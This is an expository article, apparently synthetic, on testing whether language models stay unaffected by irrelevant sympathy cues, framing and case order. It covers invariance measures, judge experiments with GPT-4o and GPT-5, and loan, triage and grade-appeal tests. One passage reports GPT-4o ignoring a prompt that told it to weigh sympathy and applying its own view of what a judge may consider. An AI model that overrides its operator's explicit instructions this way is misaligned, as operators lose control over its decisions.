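# Robustness of language models to irrelevant framing, sympathy cues and case order

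## Rules, relevant facts and irrelevant cues

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers a written request (the prompt) with text of its own. Such models now take part in decisions about people in fields that include health care, finance, legal services and education (Chun and Elkins, 2026, *The Paradox of Robustness*). Many of these decisions follow a written rule, but the model usually also receives information the rule doesn't need, such as an applicant's explanation of why she needs the money, a clerk's particular wording of the summary, or the cases that came just before. People find it hard to set such material aside. Chun and Elkins cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 studies in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors despite instructions to disregard it. Researchers who study the robustness of language models test whether a model with a rule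 in its prompt decides by that rule or is similarly influenced by text to which the rule gives no weight.

### A refund desk

Suppose a shop lets a language model run its refund desk. The policy in the prompt is to accept returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks for a refund on day 34. The main terms of the subject all apply to her request.

| Term | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
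| Stated rule | A criterion in the prompt or policy whose purpose is to settle the decision | "Returns accepted within 30 days." |
| Standard | A criterion that calls for judgment, where a rule would give a fixed test | "Returns accepted within a reasonable time." |
| Relevant fact | A fact that the stated rule makes count towards the decision | The request comes on day 34. |
| Irrelevant cue | Anything in the input to which the stated rule gives no weight | The customer mentions that the item was a birthday present. |
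| Sympathy cue | An irrelevant cue that invites pity or liking for a person in the case | The customer's father has just died. |
| Framing | A change in wording, point of view or stated source that leaves the facts the same | "34 days after delivery" becomes "four days past the deadline". |
| Case order | The position of a case in a sequence, and the decisions that came before it | The desk has just refused five late returns in a row. |

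The contrast between rules and standards comes from legal theory. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with driving. Under a limit of 65 miles per hour, only the car's speed is relevant. Under a law against driving faster than "is reasonable", someone also has to consider the weather, the traffic and anything else relevant. Korobkin treats the two as ends of a spectrum, because most rules have exceptions, and a rule with enough unpredictable exceptions works much like a standard.

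An exception to a rule can turn a sympathy cue into a relevant fact. If the shop waives the deadline after a death in the family, the father's death should affect the decision. If the deadline is "a reasonable time", the death may well count too, and a model that approves more bereaved customers has made no obvious mistake. So nobody can tell whether a sentence should affect the decision without knowing the rule. Real letters also mix relevant facts with irrelevant cues. A customer who writes about the funeral may add that the courier came a week late, which could decide the case, because the 30 days run from delivery.

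A rule can also give a result that doesn't serve its purpose, which is a harder problem. The shop presumably has a deadline so that it can resell returned items, and the day-34 item may still be in its sealed box. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, distinguishes two ways of deciding such a case. A particularistic decision-maker treats the rule as a rule of thumb and sets it aside when it gives a poor result. A rule-based decision-maker treats the rule as a reason for decision even when the outcome looks wrong. His example is a police officer who can ticket everyone who drives above 55 miles per hour. She may determine how fast a car was going, but she may not decide which speeders to excuse.

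Vignette studies show that ordinary people weigh both the letter of a rule and its spirit. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a vignette about a flat where nobody may wear shoes, so that the floor stays clean. Participants judge dirty boots and clean bare feet, where the rule's wording and purpose agree, and brand-new shoes and filthy bare feet, where they conflict. Earlier work found very high correlations between human and model answers, so a model that refunds the sealed box may be reasoning much as a person would. Experiments on irrelevant cues still count that refund as a failure to apply the stated rule, whether or not a shop would want the exception.

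### The formal idea

Chun and Elkins set the problem up as follows. Let *x* stand for the relevant facts of a case and *n* for all the other text that comes with it. For each prompt (*x*, *n*) the model *M* yields a probability distribution over the possible answers, for instance 3% approve and 97% deny. A model that follows the rule should satisfy

M(x, n₀) = M(x, n₁)

for any two pieces of other text *n₀* and *n₁*, as long as *x* stays the same. At the refund desk, day 34 with a remark about the weather and day 34 with a bereavement should give the same chance of a refund. Machine-learning researchers know the property as counterfactual invariance, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) treats as a condition on how a prediction behaves when somebody intervenes on part of the input.

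Satisfying the equation is necessary for following the rule but not sufficient, because a desk that refuses everyone also satisfies it. A rule-follower must also change its answer when *x* crosses the rule's cutoff, from approval on day 30 to denial on day 31.

Other rules in the prompt can also affect a model's verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports an experiment on judge models, which are language models that assess the output of other models. Each judge decided whether a given scenario broke a given rule, once with only that rule in the prompt and once with the full ruleset. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted by a statistically significant amount on 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, and the judges were more lenient with the full ruleset. Some of these shifts may be defensible, since one rule can properly limit another. Many of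 the large shifts involved stylistic rules such as "Be warm", which are closer to standards, but some involved rules ranked among the most important in the set.

### Why one changed answer proves nothing

A model can grant a refund on one run and refuse it on the next, even when the prompt is the same. This happens because the model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Sending the request once with the bereavement and once without it therefore can't show whether the bereavement changed the answer.

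A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, yet its answers to the same prompt can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which varies, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The company ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

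Models' verdicts can also change between runs on identical input. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave three 2024 models 500 disputes that had split American appeal judges, running each dispute 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6% of the disputes, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis; the models had weighed the arguments differently from run to run. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested newer models on an easier task, choosing the better of two answers to a question, and found far less variation and large differences between models. On one benchmark, 0.13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts flipped on identical input, compared with 4.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and between 5% and 10% of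 Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Such averages do not show which items are unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate rose to about 40% on items where its answer ever changed. A *close call* is a case that the model approves in some runs and denies in others when nothing has changed. If a model approves a case with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 2% when *p* is 0.01, 18% when it is 0.1 and 50% when it is 0.5. A change of answer in a clear-cut case is therefore much stronger evidence than the same change in a close call, although it takes many runs to establish either.

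### Drift, flips and noise

Experimenters therefore run each version of a case many times, or run many cases in both versions, and compare the totals. *Decision drift* is the approval rate with the cue minus the approval rate with a control, in percentage points. The control contains neutral text of similar length, so that length alone cannot explain a difference. If the desk approves the day-34 request in 2 of 20 runs with neutral text (10%) and in 5 of 20 with the bereavement (25%), the drift is 15 points.

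With only 20 runs per condition, this drift could easily be due to chance. Randomly dividing the seven approvals between the two sets of runs gives a split at least as uneven as five to two about four times in ten. Chun and Elkins calculate that 20 runs per condition can reliably detect only a drift of about 44 points or more. Both approvals under neutral text were also errors. If the bereavement text had also produced two approvals, the drift would have been zero, but the desk would still have broken its rule in one run in ten.

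The *flip rate* is the share of matched pairs in which the decision differs between the two versions, in either direction. For example, a model might judge 100 late requests, each in a neutral version and a version that mentions a bereavement. If it denies the neutral version and approves the other in six pairs, and does the reverse in six more, the drift is zero and the flip rate is 12%. The story may not have caused all of these flips, because a decision can also change when the identical prompt runs again. The rate of such changes is the *sampling noise*. If it is 11%, the story can account for about one pair in a hundred.

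In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but 105 individual outcomes changed between the first two runs. Of these, 56 changed in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so they nearly cancelled out. Outcomes changed most often where the judge had hardly any preference. On average, a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been ties and around 5% of those with the widest margins.

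Yorke corrects for noise by subtracting the average flip rate that each version shows when it is rerun against itself. For a yes-or-no decision, if the model approves a case with probability *p* under neutral text and *q* under the story, and the runs are independent, the flip rate left after the subtraction is (*q* − *p*)². A drift of 15 points on every case adds only 2.25 points to the flip rate, so flip rates are poor at detecting a weak push in one direction. They are more useful when a cue raises some approvals and lowers others, because those changes can cancel out in the average drift, while their squares are all positive and add up. Something like this happened when Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first. The overall score fell by a negligible 0.49 points, but outcomes changed on 6.7 percentage points more prompts than reruns would explain.

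Tests of irrelevant cues should compare their results with the effect of a neutral rewording as well as with noise from reruns, because any edit to a prompt may change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers changed. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, 14.1% changed. The difference was not statistically significant, so the gender swap gave no evidence that the model was sensitive to gender in particular. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge can become steadier across repeated calls while becoming less steady across rewordings, so neither baseline can replace the other.

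A flip rate also doesn't show which answer was right. Huang and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* about models that change their answer when a user objects, because a single flip rate counts corrected mistakes and abandoned correct answers the same way. At the refund desk, a story that changes a wrong approval on day 34 to a denial raises the flip rate as much as a story that changes a correct denial to an approval.

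### Four response patterns

None of these measures can detect a desk that refuses everyone, because its drift and flip rate are both zero. An experiment also needs a *positive control*, a change to a relevant fact that should change the decision. Here the experimenter keeps the neutral text and changes only the day of the request, from day 34 to day 29. Chun and Elkins did the same in a loan case by raising a credit score from 672 to 700, past a cut-off of 680.

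Cue and control together yield four patterns. The counts below are invented, with 20 runs in each cell.

| Responds to the rule? | Responds to the cue? | Approvals, day 34, neutral text | Approvals, day 34, bereavement | Approvals, day 29, neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Only the desk in the top row follows the rule. If the experiment left out the last column, the desk that refuses everyone would also get a perfect score. Consistent results can mislead in the same way when real models are tested. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes three language models that had to select genes using a numerical cut-off for statistical significance. Their lists were nearly identical from run to run, but some had no gene in common with the correct list.

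Passing the control does not show that a desk applies the exact deadline. A desk that applies the deadline only roughly would pass by treating 34 days as late and 29 as on time, but it might get day 31 wrong. Requests on days 30 and 31 test the cutoff itself.

The table implies two different errors, since a model can be swayed by irrelevant cues or ignore relevant facts. A shop that worries only about sad stories may instruct its desk to disregard anything personal in a customer's letter, which will reduce the drift. But if the desk then also ignores the sentence about the late courier, it will refuse a customer who was within her 30 days, and a test that varies only the bereavement will not detect the mistake.

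## A sympathetic defendant before a model acting as judge

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn wrote an appeal on a single point of law for American federal judges to decide. They varied what an earlier court had decided, which should affect the verdict, and how likeable the defendant was, which should not. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) later gave the appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model's verdicts depended strongly on the earlier court's decision and not on the defendant's likeability, while the judges had shown the opposite pattern.

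### The general's appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked the judges to imagine sitting on the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried war crimes from the wars of the 1990s. The study's *Online Appendix* reproduces the briefs and the agreed facts. A trial court has sentenced a general to 27 years for aiding and abetting war crimes in Bosnia. He was the most senior officer in a neighbouring country's army, and he kept an armed group in Bosnia supplied with ammunition, fuel and salaried officers, knowing that it was attacking civilians. He did not aim this help specifically at the crimes. The appeal depends on whether aiding and abetting requires "specific direction", meaning help directed at the crime itself. If it does, even the prosecution agrees that he must go free.

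The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, in which two features of the case each had two versions, giving four files. One feature was the general's identity. In one version he is Ante Horvat, a Croat who expresses deep regret through his lawyers and has since become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. In the other he is Borislav Vuković, a Serb who has mocked the tribunal and told the trial court that he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Remorse might properly affect a general's sentence, but the judges had to decide only whether he was guilty, and remorse is legally irrelevant to that question.

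The other feature was the precedent, an earlier court decision with authority over later cases. The binding part of a precedent is its holding, the legal point the earlier court had to settle to decide the case. Later judges may disregard any other remarks, which lawyers call dicta. They can also distinguish a precedent by showing that its facts differ in a way that matters. In some files the appeals chamber had just rejected the requirement of specific direction in *Šainović*, and in the others it had just endorsed the requirement in *Vasiljević*.

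Neither decision settled the appeal. The court made the remark in *Vasiljević* in passing, while explaining a different form of liability. *Šainović* discussed the question at length, but the man convicted there had helped his own army and been present at the scene. When Spamann described the experiment to law professors, he told them there was "no strong precedent on point".

### How judges and students decided

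Spamann and Klöhn report that 32 federal judges took part and that each had 55 minutes. Later papers report 31 judges. The appendix lists every verdict, and the table below shows how many judges upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent against conviction (*Vasiljević*) | Precedent for conviction (*Šainović*) |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

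The judges upheld Vuković's conviction in 13 of 15 cases (87%) and Horvat's in 7 of 17 (41%), a gap of 45 points. If the defendant had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time. The precedent had no detectable effect. Judges upheld the conviction in 11 of 18 cases when the precedent supported it and in 9 of 14 when the precedent opposed it. The law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the stronger effect.

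The judges wrote about the precedent, the statute and the consequences of a broad or narrow reading, and none gave the defendant's character as a reason. One judge mentioned Horvat's attitude but dismissed it, upholding the conviction "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

The evidence for the gap is weaker than it first looks, because a few judges account for much of the difference. Three judges gave written reasons that support the opposite verdict, so they probably pressed the wrong button. A fourth wrote that there had not been enough time to form a judgment, and two more gave no reasons. Correcting the first three verdicts and leaving out the other three gives 9 of 15 for Horvat and 13 of 14 for Vuković. The gap is then 33 points, and chance would produce one that large about 8% of the time. The defendant still probably affected the verdicts, but the size of the effect is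 very uncertain.

It is also unclear which part of the defendant's story had the effect. The two generals differ in nationality as well as in remorse, and a judge who had read about the Yugoslav wars might have been harder on a Serb. There was no neutral general for comparison, so the judges may have been lenient towards Horvat, harsh towards Vuković, or both.

The written reasons suggest why the precedent had so little effect even though many judges discussed it. Of the nine judges who discussed *Vasiljević*, seven declined to follow it, several because it was dicta or because the defence had quoted it out of context. Of the eleven who discussed *Šainović*, eight followed it. Many judges therefore reached the same legal conclusion from either file, that specific direction was not required.

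Law students behaved differently from the judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same test to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' verdicts were strongly associated with the precedent but not with the defendant. The students also consulted the documents in a different pattern from the judges. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed this kind of research and concluded that only experiments with real judges plausibly generalise to real courts. They found the effect of law on judges "puzzlingly weak" in the few studies that measure it directly.

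### GPT-4o on the same file

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the appeal under conditions nearly identical to those of the judges. Like the students' decisions, GPT-4o's depended strongly on precedent and showed no effect of sympathy. The precedent served as a positive control, and GPT-4o's verdict changed when the precedent did. The two generals differed in nationality, career and remorse all at once, but this is less of a problem for interpreting GPT-4o's result than the judges'. If these differences together had no effect, each probably had little effect on its own, unless some had opposite effects that cancelled out.

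The researchers then tried to make the model decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that the language model Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, describes two of the attempts. One prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to take sympathy into account. Neither worked. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" with such prompts, and the October revision reports no success.

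The second prompt told the model to consider sympathy, which made the defendant's remorse relevant, so a model that still disregarded it was not following its instructions. GPT-4o had evidently read the passages about remorse, but it applied its own idea of what a judge may consider instead of the one in the prompt. This steadiness is less reassuring than resistance to irrelevant sympathy cues, because an operator who wanted the model to show mercy in certain cases might find that it would not. The blog post attributes the model's formalism to its "architecture", but a few failed prompts aren't enough evidence for that, and training is at least as plausible a source.

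Posner and Saran write in their introduction that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. This claim is hard to accept as it stands because the relevant remark in *Vasiljević* was only dicta. A judge who upheld the conviction for that reason had a respectable legal argument, and a model that acquitted because of the remark may have given it too much authority. The result establishes that GPT-4o responded to the precedent, but not whether it responded by the right amount. An experiment could test that by adding a version in which the precedent was a clear holding on the same facts. A model that weighs precedent correctly should respond much more strongly to the holding than to the remark.

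### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

The follow-up used a problem with a firmer answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case. As Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in a crash. The judge sits in Wyoming or South Dakota and has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim, which lawyers call a choice-of-law problem. The answer matters because, in some versions, the applicable law seems to cap the friend's damages.

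Wyoming uses an old rule, *lex loci delicti*, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and requires a judge to weigh several connections, such as where the parties live. Klerman and Spamann varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 2 design: the state where the judge sat, the locations of the accident and the parties' shared home, and whether the file invited sympathy for the injured plaintiff or for the defendant.

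The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' verdicts, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did, and no evidence of a sympathy effect. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 working paper had described the evidence that rules constrain judges as stronger. It also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog, the researchers add that judges told to apply the standard tended to decide as the old rule would have required.

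In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the same problem to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. It reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. According to press accounts of the paper, the judges reached it 52% of the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

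A judge who always chose the law that was more generous to the injured friend would have scored about 50%, because there were only two possible answers and the experiment varied which was correct. The judges' score of 52% therefore fits the tendency Klerman and Spamann had noticed to compensate the victim in full whatever the law said, and doesn't have to mean that the judges tried to apply the law and failed half the time. Sympathy for a particular person isn't the only thing that can compete with a rule, since judges may also have a view about who should pay for an accident.

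In the car accident case, neither the judges nor GPT-5 showed a sympathy effect. Posner and Saran's evidence that models resist sympathy better than judges therefore comes only from the war crimes appeal. The car accident result is evidence that GPT-5 can apply a legal test without mistakes when the facts are simple and the law is supplied.

GPT-5's perfect score is stronger evidence of legal accuracy under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard. The rule depends on where the accident happened, which anyone can check in the file, while the standard requires a judge to decide how much each connection counts. *Silicon Formalism* follows Klerman and Spamann in treating any departure from the law as an error, but it grants that a judge who departs from the expected result under a standard may be using discretion the standard allows. GPT-5's score under the standard therefore shows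 that it agreed with one reading of the law every time. That may well be the best reading, but a judge who disagreed with it is not necessarily wrong.

### One model run many times

Both comparisons are between repeated runs of a model and a sample of people. The verdicts of 31 judges show how federal judges differ from one another, whereas repeated runs of GPT-4o come from the same trained system and differ only through sampling noise. They are like one judge deciding the same appeal many times with no memory of it. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how often GPT-4o would uphold this conviction, but no information about how it would decide another appeal. A significance test that counts each run as a separate judge can therefore support a conclusion only about GPT-4o in the general's case.

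The model may be much less consistent in other cases. GPT-4o often contradicted itself between identical runs on the disputes that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models how ordinary legal language applies to the facts of a dispute, and found that changing the format of the question could change the answer (*Not ready for the bench*). A result from one case and one main prompt could easily change with a different case or prompt.

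An experiment can also miss the effect of sympathy if the case seems too clear to the model. The judges' odds of upholding the conviction were 6.5 to 1 for Vuković (13 against 2) and 0.7 to 1 for Horvat (7 against 10), about nine times lower. If a model upheld Vuković's conviction in 99.9% of runs (odds of 999 to 1) and sympathy for Horvat reduced its odds by the same factor, it would still uphold his conviction in 99.1% of runs. An experiment would need thousands of runs to detect this difference of less than one percentage point. A model that treats the precedent as nearly decisive can therefore appear unaffected by sympathy even if the cue changes its odds as much as it changed the judges'. The judges as a group were divided 20 to 12 over the appeal, and one called it "a close call". A fair test of the model would use an appeal on which the model itself is divided.

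Either model's training data may also have included the experiments. Harvard Law School's *Publications* page for Spamann links to the papers on both human studies and to their replication files, and the appendix with the general's case is also public. That case closely resembled one that the tribunal had recently decided. GPT-4o did badly when asked to predict how a panel of judges would rule, which suggests that it wasn't drawing on the published result, although a model can absorb a text in training without being able to use it on request. Prior exposure would be a bigger problem for the car accident result, because a model trained on a discussion of the correct answer could score 100% without working out which law applied. Testing the models on new cases with the same legal structure, written after their training, would show whether prior exposure explains the results.

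*Silicon Formalism* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, also followed the law without exception in the car accident case, so the evidence now covers more than one company's models. But the paper's conclusion mentions that some other language models departed from the law as judges do. Not every language model is therefore formalist, and the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may reflect greater ability at legal tasks, different training or both.

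*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) also compared several models with judges, but on sentencing, where no single answer is correct. It used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, and every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. This is evidence of consistency, but the measure favours anyone who gives middling sentences, whether or not those sentences are just. The finding also does not bear directly on sympathy, since a defendant's remorse can be a proper reason for a shorter sentence.

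### Formalism, realism and the better judge

Posner and Saran call their model a formalist. Legal formalism is the view that judges decide, or ought to decide, by applying legal rules to the facts, so a defendant's likeability does not affect his guilt. This is much the same requirement as counterfactual invariance, with the general's character as the extra text. The legal realists, who criticised formalism in the early twentieth century, argued that judges' own judgment, experience and social surroundings also shape their decisions. They also stressed that legal materials often support more than one answer, as the two precedents in the general's appeal do.

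Formalism and realism can each describe how judges decide cases or set out how they should. A person can agree with the realists that sympathy affects verdicts and still wish that it didn't. The experiments provide evidence about how judges decide. In the war crimes appeal, the judges behaved roughly as realists would expect, while GPT-4o behaved roughly as formalists would want. Which of them judged better depends on the ideal, and Posner and Saran say the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions in legal philosophy that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

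They doubt that the model is better mainly because it decides like the students, and most people would agree that law students aren't qualified to be judges. The University of Chicago Law School's blog post *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The post goes further, suggesting that experienced judges depart from strict formalism because they have learned when a strict reading would be unjust.

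The argument from the students is weaker than it sounds. Students lack much that a judge needs, such as practice in running trials and assessing witnesses, but their ability to ignore a defendant's offensive remarks need not be a symptom of inexperience. Two generals who gave the same help with the same knowledge are equally guilty or equally innocent, even if one is vindictive and the other remorseful. If the judges were applying wisdom that the students had yet to acquire, it is odd that none of the judges mentioned it in their reasons. The case for departing from the law looks stronger where following it would defeat its purpose, and experiments with exceptions to a policy give more direct evidence on that question.

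Posner's lecture gives further reasons for caution that don't depend on the students. Judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, which would be difficult to reproduce for a machine. He also argues that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, without access to the motives and pressures behind the decisions. This would explain why GPT-4o dismissed sympathy even when told to consider it, since judges seldom admit to sympathy in written opinions. He adds that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The same doubt applies to people. The federal judges wrote about precedent and statutory language, but the pattern of their verdicts suggested that the defendant influenced them, and only an experiment that varied the defendant could reveal this.

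Posner told his audience that in evenly balanced cases he would rather have a person than a model "flip the coin", because people can then argue about the result. His view concerns who should answer for a decision that the law does not settle, so a model could pass every test of formalism without changing it.

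## Hardship stories in loan, triage and grade decisions

The general's appeal was a single case in which the law left room for argument. Chun and Elkins tested sympathy cues in more routine decisions, where a stated rule usually gives one correct answer. Language models acted as a loan underwriter, a triage nurse and a university officer hearing grade appeals. In clear-cut cases, an emotional plea had almost no effect on the models' decisions. The results are much less certain for the study's few cases that call for judgment.

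### One mortgage application in three versions

In the loan case mentioned earlier, the mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, below the required 680. The correct decision is to deny the loan, although the applicant's income and debts meet the rules.

Chun and Elkins prepared three versions of each case. The first adds an emotional story. In the strongest stories, the writer describes weeks of anxiety and days when they could not get out of bed, and begs for an exception. The second replaces the story with neutral text of about the same length (within 10%). The third is a positive control, which here raises the credit score to 700 and so makes approval the correct decision.

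The other eight scenarios follow the same plan. A second loan applicant has a good credit score but owes too much relative to income. One student appeals 48 hours after an exam deadline without any documents, and another has only a letter from a roommate. The triage rules give priority to a patient whose blood oxygen is below 92%, so a patient at 96% with a normal pulse has to wait. In six of the nine scenarios, the correct decision is to refuse or to make the patient wait. In the other three, it is to approve or to give priority, and giving priority counts as an approval in the figures below.

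The stories had three levels of emotional intensity, each written once in fluent prose and once in short fragments. Eight models judged every combination 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and returned 16,564 valid responses to 17,280 requests. The models included two smaller commercial ones, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two that anyone can download and run, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The run cost $5.35, so other researchers could easily repeat it.

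### Almost no drift in clear-cut cases

The drift across all eight models was −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Chun and Elkins had decided to treat any effect within 3 points of zero as too small to matter, and the whole interval lies within that range. The decision flipped in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%). Of these flips, 88 went from denial to approval and 106 from approval to denial, so the stories did not consistently shift decisions in one direction. Some of the flips are presumably sampling noise.

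More emotional stories did not have larger effects. In an earlier run with six models at temperature 0, the drift was −0.5 points for the mildest stories, −1.9 for the middle level, −0.1 for the strongest and −0.1 overall.

An average over nine scenarios could hide an effect, because a plea for leniency can't raise approvals much where the models already approve. If the stories had raised approvals by 3 points in the six refusal scenarios and nowhere else, the average would have risen by only 2. The results for individual scenarios make this unlikely. Approvals rose by 0.4 points for each of the two loans that the rules required the models to deny, and didn't change for either of the grade appeals they should have refused. The largest change was a 3.1-point drop in how often the models prioritised the patient with 96% blood oxygen, and the interval for that change includes zero.

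The bigger limitation is that the cases are easy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and one of the DeepSeek models agreed with one another on every decision. A model only has to compare two numbers to tell that a score of 672 is below 680. As with the general's appeal, a cue's effect may therefore be too small to see. Chun and Elkins answer that most real institutional decisions are clear-cut too. That may be true of loan applications as a whole, but people probably write hardship letters most often when they expect to be refused or when their case is doubtful, and these nine scenarios leave out the doubtful cases.

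The positive controls also worked less well than the conclusion requires. The models changed their decisions correctly in 82.2% of the controls, but only about half the time in two of the academic scenarios. If a model doesn't respond to a new document in a grade appeal, its failure to respond to a sad story is weak evidence of robustness. A failed control can mean either that the model missed the new fact or that the new fact didn't settle the case. The second explanation is plausible under the academic rules, because a late appeal needs both outside verification and either a finished assignment or a dated draft, so a model that saw only one of the two would be right to refuse. The loan and triage results are less affected by this problem, so they are better evidence for robustness.

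### Removing the instructions to ignore the story

In the main experiment, the prompt had several safeguards to keep the story from affecting the decision. It included an instruction to consider only admissible facts, and it labelled the story as inadmissible. The loan rules also had a separate rule excluding hardship stories, and the answer form had a field where the model had to list the inadmissible facts it had ignored. Few real applications have so many safeguards, so Chun and Elkins removed them in a series of ablations, which are experiments that take away one part of a set-up to test whether the result depends on it.

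They first varied the label and the instruction. In one version of the prompt, they labeled the story "additional context" and told the models to decide strictly on the facts and rules. In another, they labeled it an "applicant statement" and gave no instruction about it. The drift was −1.1 points in the first version and +1.0 in the second. But both versions kept the rules that excluded personal stories, so even the second prompt included grounds for disregarding the story.

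The next experiment removed those rules as well. It also moved the story into the list of facts, next to entries such as the credit score, to test whether the models had been skipping it as a separate block of text. The table gives the drift for each combination.

| Rules excluding stories | Position of the story | Drift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Separate block | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.6 |
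| Present | Among the facts | +1.1 | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| Removed | Separate block | −0.3 | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Removed | Among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |

Chun and Elkins describe the result in the last row as within their equivalence range. The estimate of +2.4 is within that range, but its interval extends to +5.8, almost twice the limit. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with one that they would consider large enough to matter. Moving the story in among the facts raised the drift by 2.3 points on average, more than removing the rules did (0.9 points). This is weak evidence that a clearly separate story may be easier for a model to disregard. Even when moved, the story had its own labelled field, whereas an applicant writing an ordinary letter might mention an illness and a salary in the same sentence.

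Several other changes made little difference. Dropping the field for ignored facts gave a drift of −0.1 points, and letting the models answer in free text gave −0.8. Two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, had a drift of −1.4, though with an interval from −9.3 to +6.5. In its visible reasoning, one of them, DeepSeek R1, typically mentioned the emotional material, classified it as irrelevant to the procedure and then applied the rules. The model had therefore noticed the story, though this reasoning may not have produced its decision.

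The models might also have memorized the usual answers instead of applying the rules in the prompt, since credit-score cut-offs of 680 and oxygen limits of 92% are common in textbooks. To test this, Chun and Elkins wrote four new scenarios with unusual limits: a credit score of 723, a debt-to-income ratio of 37.5%, a blood glucose level of 187 mg/dL and a change of 0.37 in a student's grade average. Three models made 480 decisions, with and without the hardship story, and all were correct. This is good evidence that the models were applying the limits in the prompt.

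In the same test, every decision was correct, yet the reported interval for the drift runs from −7.3 to +7.7 points. The calculation seems to treat all the decisions as draws from one pool, so the interval's width mostly reflects the mix of cases to approve and cases to deny. For the same reason, the wide intervals in the table probably overstate the uncertainty about these scenarios. They provide little information about how the models would handle other scenarios, since the ablations used the same nine.

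### When the criterion calls for judgment

Chun and Elkins also tested three cases they considered ambiguous, one from each field. The loan applicant has a credit score of exactly 680, a debt-to-income ratio of 39.8% against a limit of 40%, and an income figure that only just matches the documents. A human underwriter might hesitate, but the application meets every rule, and the models approved it in every run.

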